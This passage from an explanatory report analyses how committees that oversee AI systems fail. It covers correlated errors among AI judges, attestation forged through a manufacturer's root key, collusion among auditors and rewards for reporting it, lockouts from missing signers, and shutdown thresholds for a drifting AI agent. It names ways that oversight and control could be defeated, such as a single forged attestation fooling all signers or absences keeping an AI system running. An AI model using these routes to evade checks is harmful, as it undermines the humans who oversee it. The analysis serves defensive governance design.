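For n reviewers whose misses have pairwise correlation ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling:

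effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of reviewers is how many unrelated reviewers would give the same variance in average error. Averaging over n unrelated reviewers divides the variance by n, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For five reviewers at ρ = 0.5, it is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.67.

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
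|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.00 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 2 |

As the number of reviewers n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a committee of any size counts as at most two independent reviewers. The formula covers honest mistakes, but not stolen keys or members who deliberately agree to sign something false.

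### Nine AI judges with two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

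The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where Kohli would have expected fewer than one if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

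Choosing models from different companies did not make their votes independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped.

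Kohli measured between 1.99 and 2.48 effective votes on three other sets of questions. All four tasks involved choosing from two or three fixed answers, so the correlation may differ for open-ended work such as auditing code. It may also differ for newer models. The majority answer was debatable on some ambiguous questions, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes.

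*SynthAVE* (2026) gives a similar count but a better result for the panel. Its 21 AI judges for online shopping data had an average correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. A panel can therefore be worth having even if most of its members add little. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, so varying the models helped more than varying the prompts.

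These figures are relevant to AI panels, such as He and Yu's panel of language models, and to human organisations that use AI to check what they sign. If each of the hospital's five bodies bought a different company's model, the regulator could still get the equivalent of only about two independent opinions.

### What the correlation leaves out

Both studies could calculate correlations because they had answers to compare the votes with, which a regulator appointing a committee usually lacks. Two reviewers who agree on an entry may both be right or may both have missed the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that nobody can yet estimate how much each shared component contributes to joint failures. They propose planting known faults in test agents and measuring which ones each auditor misses. Dai and colleagues similarly planted false records, but to test an outside ledger. Results for one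 kind of fault may not hold for another.

Even an accurate correlation between pairs of reviewers does not determine how often a whole committee fails. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of about 0.44, and compare two explanations: either a shared component makes every reviewer miss certain faults, or faults vary in difficulty. Under both explanations, two reviewers miss the same fault about 4.9% of the time. With nine reviewers, the chance that all of them miss it is 4.6% under the shared-component explanation but only 0.9% if difficulty varies. Distinguishing the two explanations requires tests with at least three reviewers.

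Reviewers can also fail together without sharing anything. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. Later theorists attributed this to particularly difficult inputs, which programmers who have never met can all get wrong. Committee members with different owners, models and data can likewise all miss the same well-hidden leak.

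### The manufacturer as an extra signer

Some proposals let signers rely on remote attestation, the kind of hardware-signed report that WhatsApp users' phones already check, instead of the company's word. If the hospital's regulator wanted to confirm that a server was running an approved auditing program, the process would be:

1. The regulator sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash together with the random number.
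3. The regulator checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at the processor manufacturer's root key.
4. The regulator compares the hash with that of the approved program and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so the server can't reuse an old report.

Bicakci lists the three checks in the last two steps. The signature check depends on the manufacturer. In *RFC 9334*, which describes how remote attestation works, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain that whoever checks the report typically stores the manufacturer's key and trusts the manufacturer to vouch for its own devices. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer also knows the processor's signing key or the secret it is derived from.

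*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this hardware to test AI models. A developer wants to keep its model's weights secret, and an auditor wants to keep its test questions secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them. Both check a remote attestation of an isolated part of a server before sending their encrypted files there. The server runs the test and releases one overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A public log records this attestation, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

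Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's hardware and ran three benchmarks on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. They expect a version on suitable graphics processors to be much faster. The developer and the auditor do not need to trust each other, but both have to trust Amazon.

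Suppose the hospital's five bodies sign an audit finding only after checking such an attestation, and all five checks rely on the same manufacturer's root key. Anyone who can misuse that key can deceive all five with one forged attestation, even without being elected as a signer. The regulator would then count five genuine signatures from five honest bodies. For this kind of failure, their correlation is 1 and the effective number of signers is one.

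*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the design does not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake machine. The manufacturer can usually also sign updates to the hardware's built-in software, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as a problem for parties that do not trust the manufacturer.

Attestation also doesn't make the attested program independent of the company under audit. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an AI auditor runs inside the hardware and answers questions about private files with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In the prototype, the owner of the files chooses which outside language model the auditor uses. A company could pick the model its own agent runs on. The attestation would still be valid, but Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade for shared components would be low.

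In 2025 researchers disclosed attacks on the hardware that let someone with physical access to a server extract its secrets and, on some processors, forge attestations. Sakurai expects a lasting fix to require new hardware, and in the meantime proposes a second certificate from the organisation that manages the server. Whoever checks an attestation would confirm that it and the certificate name the same processor. This check added about 5 milliseconds in tests.

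The organisation that issues the second certificate vouches that the server is somewhere an attacker can't reach. Sakurai assumes that this organisation keeps attackers away from its machines. If the company under audit manages the server, the company itself has physical access, so its own certificate would not reassure the regulator. The certificate also relies on the processor number that the manufacturer vouches for, so the manufacturer's root key is still needed.

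Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware and letting each party choose which attestation to trust. If the regulator required matching results from three manufacturers, a forger would have to defeat all three. But each machine would hold the model's weights and the test questions, so a thief could steal both by breaking into any one of them.

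## Deliberate collusion and rewards for reporting it

Five bodies with separate owners, staff and software can still agree to sign something false. In the hospital case, the audit firm, the insurer and the standards institute are enough to validate the false entry naming the patient's doctor as the recipient. An accountable signature scheme would identify the three signers, but only after someone discovered that the entry was false.

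Outsiders may never discover collusion, so some cryptographers have tried to get the evidence from the colluders themselves. In their designs, colluding leaves at least one participant with proof of it, and that participant earns a reward for handing it over. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) proposed an early version in which every member pays a deposit into escrow. If someone proves that members colluded, the escrow rewards the reporter and destroys the remaining deposits. One of the paper's examples is a lottery in which a group's joint signature determines the winning ticket. If that signature exists before ticket sales close, members must have colluded.

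### Opening a secret too early

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a secret that members hold in shares until an agreed time. Suppose the hospital's five bodies share the key to an encrypted copy of the agent's emails, and any three may open the copy, but only after a patient complains. With ordinary secret sharing, three of them could open it early without anyone else knowing.

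The hospital could sign each share before handing it out. If the insurer then produced the audit firm's signed share, the audit firm must have leaked it. But colluders could avoid leaving this evidence by passing on their shares without the signatures, or by running a joint computation that opens the emails without showing any member another's share.

Dziembowski and colleagues therefore require a huge number of hashes to open the secret. A single computer can calculate these quickly, but the researchers assume that computers that don't trust each other can't do so through a joint computation. At least one colluder therefore has to do the work on its own machine, which leaves it with data that proves another member's involvement.

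That colluder can send the proof to a judge. The judge can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the members' deposits and confiscates the deposit of anyone proved to have colluded. Checking a proof requires no secret information, so the colluder could also publish it to damage the accused member's reputation. An honest member is safe from false accusations even if all the other members and the owner of the secret conspire against it.

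A member that refuses to collude gets no proof, because only participants obtain the data. The scheme also depends on distrust among the colluders. A single party that controls enough shares can open the secret with no one else involved who might report it, much as Sky Mavis could obtain five signatures on its own. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extended the protection to cover colluders who use a trusted third party, but they still assume that no large group of members trusts each other.

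Snitching is poorly suited to everyday signing. Three dishonest members who use FROST never rebuild the key, so they leave no proof of this kind. If the members held snitching shares instead, they would have to rebuild the key to sign, and the first honest signature would give one member the whole key.

### Selling access to encrypted data

Members can also collude by selling what they are supposed to protect. In threshold decryption, any t of n members can decrypt a message together. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem consider t or more members who build and sell a decoder, a program that decrypts messages by itself.

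Without tracing, members risk nothing by selling a decoder, because it need not reveal whose keys went into it. Even a list of key shares would prove little, because in common schemes t members can work out everyone else's shares and could sell those to frame their colleagues.

Boneh and colleagues design the keys so that an investigator can trace a decoder to at least one of the sellers without reading its code. The investigator feeds the decoder specially prepared messages and identifies the seller from its answers. The buyer holds the decoder, so a whistleblower has to pass it to the investigator. Someone with authority over the members then has to punish those identified.

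Tracing has limits. A decoder built by fewer than t members needs help from other members to work, and for some such decoders an investigator can only confirm or reject a suspected group. The method also does not cover sellers who keep the decoder and decrypt messages on request. Boneh and colleagues think some buyers would refuse such a service because the sellers would read each message first.

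### A signature missing from the log

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that suits a signing committee better. If the hospital's agreement requires every message the committee signs to appear in a public log, a valid signature on a message missing from the log proves that at least three members signed in secret. Whoever received the signature can submit it anonymously to a smart contract that punishes the committee.

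Kelkar and colleagues prove that no one can demonstrate that an entry is missing from the log if the log reveals nothing about its messages. A list of hashes would reveal enough, so the committee would not have to publish patients' data.

This could expose a committee that signed a second version of an entry to show only to a court, but it would not expose the false entry about the patient's doctor if the three colluders logged it like any other entry.

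### Deposits, rewards and threats

A colluder who can prove the collusion still needs a reason to report it. Kelkar and colleagues analyse this as a game in which every member tries to maximise its own profit. Suppose a committee has five members and all five must take part for collusion to succeed (t = 5 in their notation). Each has paid a deposit of $1 million (D), and collusion would earn each of them $100,000.

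If exactly one report of collusion arrives, the reporter receives all five members' deposits. If two or more arrive, every member loses its deposit and nobody gets a reward. Without this second rule, all five could report, split the money and keep their profits from colluding.

A lone reporter receives $5 million, including its own deposit, and so gains $4 million. Each member therefore does better by reporting if the others stay silent. If one member reports, the other four each lose $1 million after earning only $100,000. Members who foresee this will not join, and the plan fails without all five.

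The colluders know the rule too, and may agree in advance that members lose money if anyone reports. Kelkar and colleagues call this "smart collusion" and reach three main results:

- **No reporting scheme deters collusion unconditionally.** A reporter can't gain more than the other members' deposits, so a large enough threat always outweighs the reward. Anonymous reporting does not solve this, because the colluders can threaten everyone with a loss as soon as any report appears. The result holds even if the proof names every colluder.
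- **Modest deposits can withstand much larger threats.** With a deposit of D per member, the scheme can withstand threatened losses of up to roughly (t − 1)D per colluder. In the example this is 4 × $1 million, or $4 million.
- **No other scheme with the same deposit can do much better.** Threatened losses of about (t − 1)D per colluder, again $4 million, defeat any scheme with deposit D.

The $4 million limit is approximate because it also depends on what collusion is worth. After a report, each of the other four members has lost $1 million and earned $100,000, for a net loss of $900,000. All four will take part only if the colluders can force a reporter to cover these losses, which requires a threat of at least $3.6 million. In general, if each colluder earns V, the scheme withstands threats of up to (t − 1)(D − V).

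| Profit per colluder (V) | Threatened loss per colluder that the scheme withstands |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | $4 million |
| $100,000 | $3.6 million |
| $500,000 | $2 million |
| $900,000 | $400,000 |
| $1 million or more | No guaranteed protection |

This effect helps large committees most. If collusion takes 1,000 members and each adds $1,000 to a deposit that covers V, the committee can withstand threats of almost $1 million. Collusion on the hospital's committee takes only three members, so deposits of $1 million would withstand threats of at most $2 million.

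Kelkar and colleagues also found a setting in which threats fail. Suppose a committee runs a permanent signing service, and a passing customer obtains a signature that is missing from the log. The committee's deposits stay in place indefinitely, so the customer can report at any time. To keep the customer quiet, the members would have to hold its money forever, which few customers would accept. A deposit just above V is then enough. An AI company under oversight, by contrast, deals with the committee for years and has little reason to report a secret signature that it wanted.

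### Honest members can lose their deposits

When a proof shows that members colluded but not which ones, Kelkar and colleagues' scheme takes everyone's deposit. If three of the hospital's five bodies used FROST to sign in secret, the other two, the laboratory and the patients' association, would lose their deposits too. An accountable signature would avoid this by identifying the signers.

Gong, Kate and colleagues study a similar race to report collusion over shared secrets in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*. The first reporter wins a reward and everyone else pays a penalty. This works if at least two members of every possible colluding group care about money. Suppose the standards institute colludes with the audit firm and the insurer, and only the institute cares about money. It can help them recover the secret, then report the collusion and collect the reward,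 while the two honest bodies pay penalties.

A proposed remedy is to let only certain groups recover the secret. In one example with seven members, only seven trios can do so, and every pair of members belongs to exactly one of these trios. If two members of a trio report, their names identify the third. This protects honest members as long as at most two members are indifferent to money.

The arrangement has two drawbacks. Three absent members can be enough to block the group, whereas an ordinary 3-of-7 rule would require five. In this example, the scheme also deters collusion only if every member cares about money.

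### What a program can check

All these rewards require proof that a program can check, and a false audit finding usually leaves none. Suppose three auditors sign a statement that a model passed a safety test when it failed. They use their own keys, share no secret and publish the finding in the required log. The signatures are valid, and a smart contract cannot examine the model to check whether it passed.

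Someone then has to judge the report. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose deposits and rewards for AI-controlled robots and assume that the system manager is honest. They argue that a dishonest manager could compromise the system without help from colluding robots. To discourage false accusations, a robot that reports others must also put down a deposit, which it loses if the report is invalid.

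In simulations and experiments with physical robots, the system performed about as well as one without collusion. The robots were independent and pursued the payoffs they were given, so the tests don't show how auditors or governments would respond. The system also assumes that the manager is honest, which is a large assumption in AI oversight because a signing committee exists to avoid relying on a single party.

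Penalties may not work on AI signers. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer can copy a penalised agent or change it slightly and deploy it as a new one. A deposit from the organisation that runs the agent would be harder to escape.

### The price of a false signature

To set a deposit, a regulator also needs to estimate what collusion is worth. Kelkar and colleagues give an easy case in which a committee holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. If any three of its five members can steal $3 million, each of the three stands to gain $1 million. Without threats against those who report collusion, a deposit slightly above $1 million deters them. If the scheme must also repay the wallet's owner, the deposit has to exceed $1.2 million.

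They find no such limit for a general signing service, because signatures on two conflicting documents could be worth any amount. A safety finding that lets a company release a new model has the same problem. Its value depends on the company's future revenue, which could far exceed any deposit a university laboratory or patients' association could afford.

When the committee cannot estimate the value, Kelkar and colleagues suggest that the client state how much protection it wants and pay a premium for it. The hospital might do this for the damages it would owe after a data leak. It is much harder to estimate the harm that a dangerous model could do to people who never dealt with the committee.

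### States, auditors and their staff

Rewards have little effect on members who trust each other and care about something more than money. Gong (2025) notes in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* that Kelkar and colleagues consider only members who respond to money. Two earlier designs also cover coalitions whose members never harm each other. Against such coalitions, rewards can only limit their size, and only when the secret loses value as more members learn it.

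Allied governments could form such a coalition. If several of them wanted a false statement about a military AI system, losing a $1 million deposit would probably not deter them, and an official who reported the plan might face prosecution at home. A threshold that requires signatures from rival states would offer more protection, because the rivals would have their own reasons to refuse.

Audit firms respond to money, and some could lose far more than $1 million in business if clients stopped trusting them. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest that reputation can replace deposits, but damaging a firm's reputation doesn't raise money for a reward. In the five-member example, the reporter's $4 million came from the other members' deposits. Without deposits, an auditor that reported its own collusion would damage its reputation and receive no reward.

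Competition law gives companies another reason to confess. Authorities offer immunity or a smaller fine to cartel members that come forward, and the first to do so usually gets the best terms. In 2016, the European Commission fined a European cartel of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel, according to Idowu and colleagues. A regulator could similarly let the first auditor to confess keep its accreditation.

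An auditor's staff can also report collusion that their employer will not report. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced rewards for individuals who report antitrust crimes connected with the postal service. They can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government collects, according to Steptoe's *One Million Reasons to Report an Antitrust Crime*. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* announced a $1 million reward in January 2026. The whistleblower's information had led to a $3.28 million fine for EBLOCK, an online auction company for used vehicles.

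Such programmes need no cryptographic proof, because investigators can weigh emails and testimony. An employee of one of the three auditors could hand over the messages in which the auditors agreed to pass the model. That employee would need protection from retaliation. Two US senators introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect current and former AI employees who report violations of the law or failures to respond to substantial dangers, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The announcement describes the bill as protecting people who develop and deploy AI, so the bill might not cover an outside auditor's employees.

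## When signers are missing or refuse to sign

Deposits and whistleblower rewards are aimed at members who sign something false, so they don't help when a statement is true and too few members sign it. A professional association of cryptographers had a similar problem in 2025, when it lost the result of its election because one of three keys was missing.

### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) has elected board members with Helios, an online voting system, every year since 2010, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026). Voters encrypt their ballots, and people called trustees decrypt the tally. Each trustee creates a separate key pair, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain in *REACTIVE*. The system combines the public keys into one key for encrypting ballots, and decrypting the tally requires every trustee's private key.

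IACR (2025) required all three of its election trustees to take part in decryption, a 3-of-3 rule, so that no two of them could work out the outcome or read individual votes by themselves. When voting ended, two trustees uploaded their shares of the decryption. The third had irretrievably lost their private key, which IACR called an honest mistake, so nobody could decrypt the tally. On 21 November IACR declared the election void and started a new one with the same candidates, to run until 20 December. The trustee who had lost the key resigned, and IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised the trustees a written procedure.

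IACR had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out, as heise online's *WTF* remarks. The stricter rule is also simpler to implement. According to Benaloh and colleagues, creating keys for an all-trustees rule takes about a dozen lines of code, which an expert can review on the spot. A general threshold scheme needs secret channels between the trustees and several rounds of messages. Three people around a table can use a shortcut and each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys between them, so they can finish the count but can also read the votes.

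The arithmetic of thresholds is the same for decrypting and signing, but a lost key does more damage in decrypting, which is what the trustees were doing. Voters had already encrypted their ballots under the combined key, so no new committee could have opened them. If a member of the hospital's committee loses its key, the regulator can accept a new list of members, who can sign the entry again. Some relying parties can't switch so easily. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, calls replacing the master key of the internet's naming system "uniquely complex", because computers worldwide have to update their settings.

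### The price of a threshold

Suppose each member is unavailable with probability 5% and, separately, corrupt with probability 5%, and that members fail independently.

| Rule | Too few members to sign | Enough corrupt members to sign improperly |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Under 3-of-3, the chance that all three members are available is 0.95³, or 85.7%, and the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Under 2-of-3, signing stops if at least two members are missing, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The chance that at least two members are corrupt is also 0.7%.

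On these assumptions, IACR's new rule makes a lockout about 20 times less likely and collusion about 58 times more likely. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to expose people's votes than to rerun an election. A 3-of-5 rule makes both lockout and collusion less likely than a 2-of-3 rule does, but IACR would have to find two more trustees.

The 5% is only an illustration, and it is generous to assume that members fail independently. If they always failed together, every figure in the table would be 5%.

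### Committees that must never contradict themselves

The table covers improper signatures on a statement that every honest member would reject. Some committees must also avoid signing two conflicting statements. For example, a committee has failed if it tells the regulator that an AI system is off and tells the data centre to keep it running, even if each honest member saw only one of the two messages.

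Let f be the number of dishonest members. They may refuse to sign, so the others must be able to reach the threshold without them:

k ≤ n − f

They may instead sign both statements. Two groups of k members fill 2k places from a pool of n, so at least 2k − n members belong to both groups. An honest member never signs both statements. The conflict is therefore impossible if the overlap is larger than the number of dishonest members:

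2k − n > f

The first condition allows a threshold of at most k = n − f. Substituting that value into the second gives n − 2f > f, so n must be at least 3f + 1, the condition Syta and colleagues give for log witnesses. For example, a committee needs at least seven members to tolerate two dishonest ones.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains the same bound for a service that runs as copies on several computers. The service has to carry on after hearing from n − f copies, because the other f may be faulty and never answer. But the silent copies may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers received may come from faulty copies. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which still have to outnumber the f faulty ones.

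The hospital's committee has enough members to tolerate one dishonest body, but its threshold of three is too low because, as with log witnesses, two groups of three may have only the dishonest body in common. If each body has a 5% chance of being corrupt, there is a 22.6% chance that at least one of the five is.

With a threshold of four, the committee can sign contradictory statements only if at least three members are corrupt, which happens 0.1% of the time. But two absences are now enough to stop it from signing, which happens 2.3% of the time instead of 0.1%. A committee that only certifies log entries might reasonably keep the lower threshold and publish everything it signs, since anyone who sees both statements can prove the contradiction.

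### Lost, locked out, forbidden or unwilling

Members may fail to sign because they have lost their key, temporarily can't access it, are legally barred from using it, or don't want to sign. These causes call for different responses but can look identical to outsiders.

The group that guards the master key of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, faced an outage and official restrictions in early 2020. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, holds a signing session four times a year. The master key sits in a tamper-proof device that needs three of seven smart cards to work (RIPE NCC, 2020). Seven community members each hold the key to a safe-deposit box containing one of the cards.

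In February 2020 a mechanism protecting the safes malfunctioned the day before a session, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). The members only had to wait for access, because nobody had lost a key. Three of them could stay a few extra days, and the publication schedule left enough time for the delay, as one of the three recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

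The next session was due in April, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Davies (2020) reported in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some participants withdrew for personal reasons or because of "government/company restrictions", and others had no flights. A member under a legal ban may be willing to sign and have a working key. Waiting helps only if the ban ends, and a spare member in the same country may be banned too, so choosing members from many countries protects against one government's ban. But ICANN acknowledges in *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* that spreading the roles around the world, which normally reduces risk, made the April session much harder to hold.

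Waiting doesn't help when a signer has lost a key, and the signer may not notice the loss for months. Scroll's *Security Council* describes a committee of 12 that can change a blockchain network's software in an emergency. Its members must periodically prove that they still have their keys. A similar check just before IACR's vote would have revealed any key that was already missing.

Strategic refusal is harder to deal with, because members should refuse when they think a statement is false. If three of the hospital's five bodies stop signing until the company agrees to higher fees, they have the same power to block as three bodies that have found a real fault. States with a veto over AI chip rules could bargain in the same way. The regulator could require a signed refusal with reasons, which would at least separate objections from absences, but it might not be able to disprove a false excuse.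 IACR's election page showed which trustee had not uploaded a share, but not why. In another election, a trustee who wanted a rerun could claim to have lost a key, and the page would look the same.

### Spare members, new shares and deadlines

The simplest remedy for absence is to appoint more members. With the same 5% figures, if the hospital's committee grows from five to seven and keeps a threshold of three, the chance that it can't sign falls from 0.1% to 0.0006%. But the chance that it contains at least three corrupt members roughly triples, to 0.4%, because there are more members who could be bribed.

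The regulator could instead keep the spares in reserve until a regular member drops out, but then someone has to decide who has dropped out. Castro and Liskov warn about systems that exclude members for being slow, since an attacker can delay an honest member's messages until the others treat it as faulty, which is generally easier than taking control of it. If the company ran the message service, it could make the laboratory appear absent and get a more lenient substitute.

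Share renewal replaces a lost share of a common key. In a k-of-n committee, any k members who still have their shares can jointly issue new ones, including one for a replacement member. A 3-of-5 committee can recover from two lost shares but not three, and a 3-of-3 committee cannot recover from losing even one. The members who carry out a renewal decide who receives a new share, so they can leave out a colleague who keeps objecting.

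A plain list of public keys has a similar weakness if the members control the list. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* requires any change to the register of authorised signers to be signed under the existing rules. This stops an AI system from adding its own signer. But if too many signers lose their keys, nobody can approve their replacements. An outsider with the power to reset the register could break the deadlock, but could also replace the whole committee at any other time.

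A deadline fixes what silence means after, say, 24 hours. If silence counts as refusal, missing members still block the request, and the deadline only sets when to try something else. If it counts as consent, the company can get a doubtful request approved without an accomplice by submitting it when signers are likely to be away, such as on New Year's Eve.

Members can also sign in advance. At the April 2020 session, ICANN produced nine months of signed material instead of the usual three, so it would not need another session that year. This removed the risk of absences, but members also lost two later chances to object.

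### Emergency keys

ICANN had prepared a series of options for the April root KSK ceremony. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Kisteleki, 2020) quotes the first three: a normal session, a later session with only US-based members, and a disaster-recovery session with only staff. Kisteleki asked how the absent members' keys would be used in the staff-only session.

According to Domain Incite, four members each sent their key in a tamper-evident bag to a different employee, who stood in for them. The rule still required three of seven keys, but employees of a single organisation now held enough to satisfy it. ICANN streamed the session, and the members and independent auditors watched remotely. These precautions would have made misuse easier to notice, but the remote observers couldn't have stopped it by withholding a key.

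ICANN also had to change its own rules. Its *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* records that a revision on 6 April allowed the fallbacks once management had authorised them. This gave management a say over when the outside members could be absent. The session also put off replacing members, according to Kühne.

Some blockchain networks write emergency powers into their rules. Arbitrum has a council of 12. Nine members can change the network's software immediately, while seven can do so only after delays totalling 13 days, according to a proposal on Goverland. The delay gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike the change. An immediate change also needs no vote by Arbitrum's token holders, according to L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026). The higher threshold makes the emergency power harder to abuse, but four missing members can block it, compared with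 six for the slower route.

A narrower power does less damage if the wrong people control it. The council at ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses, can cancel proposals but cannot make changes. This power was due to expire on 24 July 2026. ENS's *Renewal of the Security Council* recommended renewing it, because the threat that had justified it remained, and adding a way to extend the new expiry date. ENS then asked voters to elect a successor council with a threshold of five out of eight instead of four, and a procedure for removing members who exceed their mandate. The expiry date forced a public decision about the emergency power, which ENS kept.

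Emergency powers also tend to cover more than emergencies. In August 2026, voters at ZKsync, another blockchain network, approved the ZKsync Security Council's *Update Emergency Upgrade Terminology and Classification* (2026), which renamed "emergency upgrades" to "instant upgrades" and split them into security patches and responses to emergencies.

### What an AI system should do without a quorum

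In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, an AI agent that keeps drifting from its approved behaviour halts until an authorised person, or k of n people, signs a decision about it. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, the agent halted 3,812 times. Its software resolved 2,012 of these halts, and the other 1,800 all received a signature. But the simulation had only one signer, who was never absent and whose decisions were made by an automatic policy. The paper's proof that every halt gets resolved does not cover unreachable signing devices. A real committee asked for 1,800 signatures would miss some, and the agent would stay halted.

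Whether halting is the safe choice depends on what the committee has failed to sign.

| Request without a quorum | If nothing changes | If the request goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | The harm doesn't happen | The harm may be permanent |
| Safety patch | A known flaw stays open | The company can pass off any change as a patch |
| Shutdown order | The system keeps running | A single false order can halt a useful service |

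For a harmful action, such as emailing thousands of patient files to an unknown address, the agent should wait. It is hard to recognise such actions without sending everything to the committee. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the dangerous ones and allow the low-risk ones. Only the rest go to a person, because too many requests lead people to approve by reflex. The same sorting could determine what the agent does if nobody replies, so that it can file a document without a quorum but can't delete it.

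A safety patch is less clear-cut. Suppose a flaw lets strangers read patient files and only two of the hospital's five bodies answer. One compromise is to switch off the affected function until a third replies. If the hospital can't do without the function, the company could install the patch and remove it after a week unless the committee confirms it. This works only if removing the patch undoes its effects, which it wouldn't if the patch had already sent data elsewhere.

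Missing signatures usually block a risky action, but with a shutdown order they keep the system running. If stopping the system takes three of five signatures, three absent members are enough to prevent it, and a company that wants the system to run only has to persuade three members to delay. A lower threshold, such as letting any two of the five pause the system, suits this case better. Under the earlier assumptions, too few members would be available to order a pause 0.003% of the time, and enough would be corrupt to force a needless one 2.3% of the time. That may be acceptable if a pause is easy to reverse, but it may not be if doctors rely on the system during treatment.

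Someone also has to be able to end the pause. Scroll let a small group pause its network indefinitely, and only a majority of its council could lift the pause. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* points out that a blocking minority of the council could therefore have kept the network frozen. Scroll responded by letting a minority of the council lift the pause. L2BEAT also accepts a pause that expires automatically. Both solutions make sense if a frozen network is the main danger. If the pause were on a dangerous AI system, automatic expiry would let it restart just because members were absent.

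The regulator could instead require three of five members to renew the system's permission to run each month. If three members are missing or refuse, the permission expires and the system shuts down. Signatures made with the DNS master key also expire, and computers that check them then reject the affected answers. ICANN's last resort in 2020, if nobody could use the key, was to suspend signing at the top level of the DNS, according to Domain Incite. Names would then have gone without the protection that signatures provide. A hospital that depended on an AI agent would have the same incentive to drop the signature requirement and keep the agent running.

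## Who appoints, pays and inspects AI auditors

An auditor's refusal to sign a false finding protects the public only if the company can't hire another auditor who will. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, mostly choose their own outside evaluators, and each stage of that relationship gives the company some influence over the result.

### How a company gains influence over its auditor

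Suppose a company wants an outside finding that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. It can influence the auditor in four steps:

1. It picks the auditor, perhaps after asking several firms how they would test the model.
2. It pays the auditor, or at least negotiates the terms of the work.
3. It decides which versions of the model, documents and staff the auditor can see, and for how long.
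4. It decides whether to invite the auditor back for the next model.

None of these steps requires a bribe. As in the hospital case, dropping one critic is enough to warn the rest.

The first step alone can produce a false finding. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of overlooking a certain fault, independently of the others. A company with that fault that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of an undeserved pass. If it could collect draft opinions from ten auditors and publish only the most favourable, the chance would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

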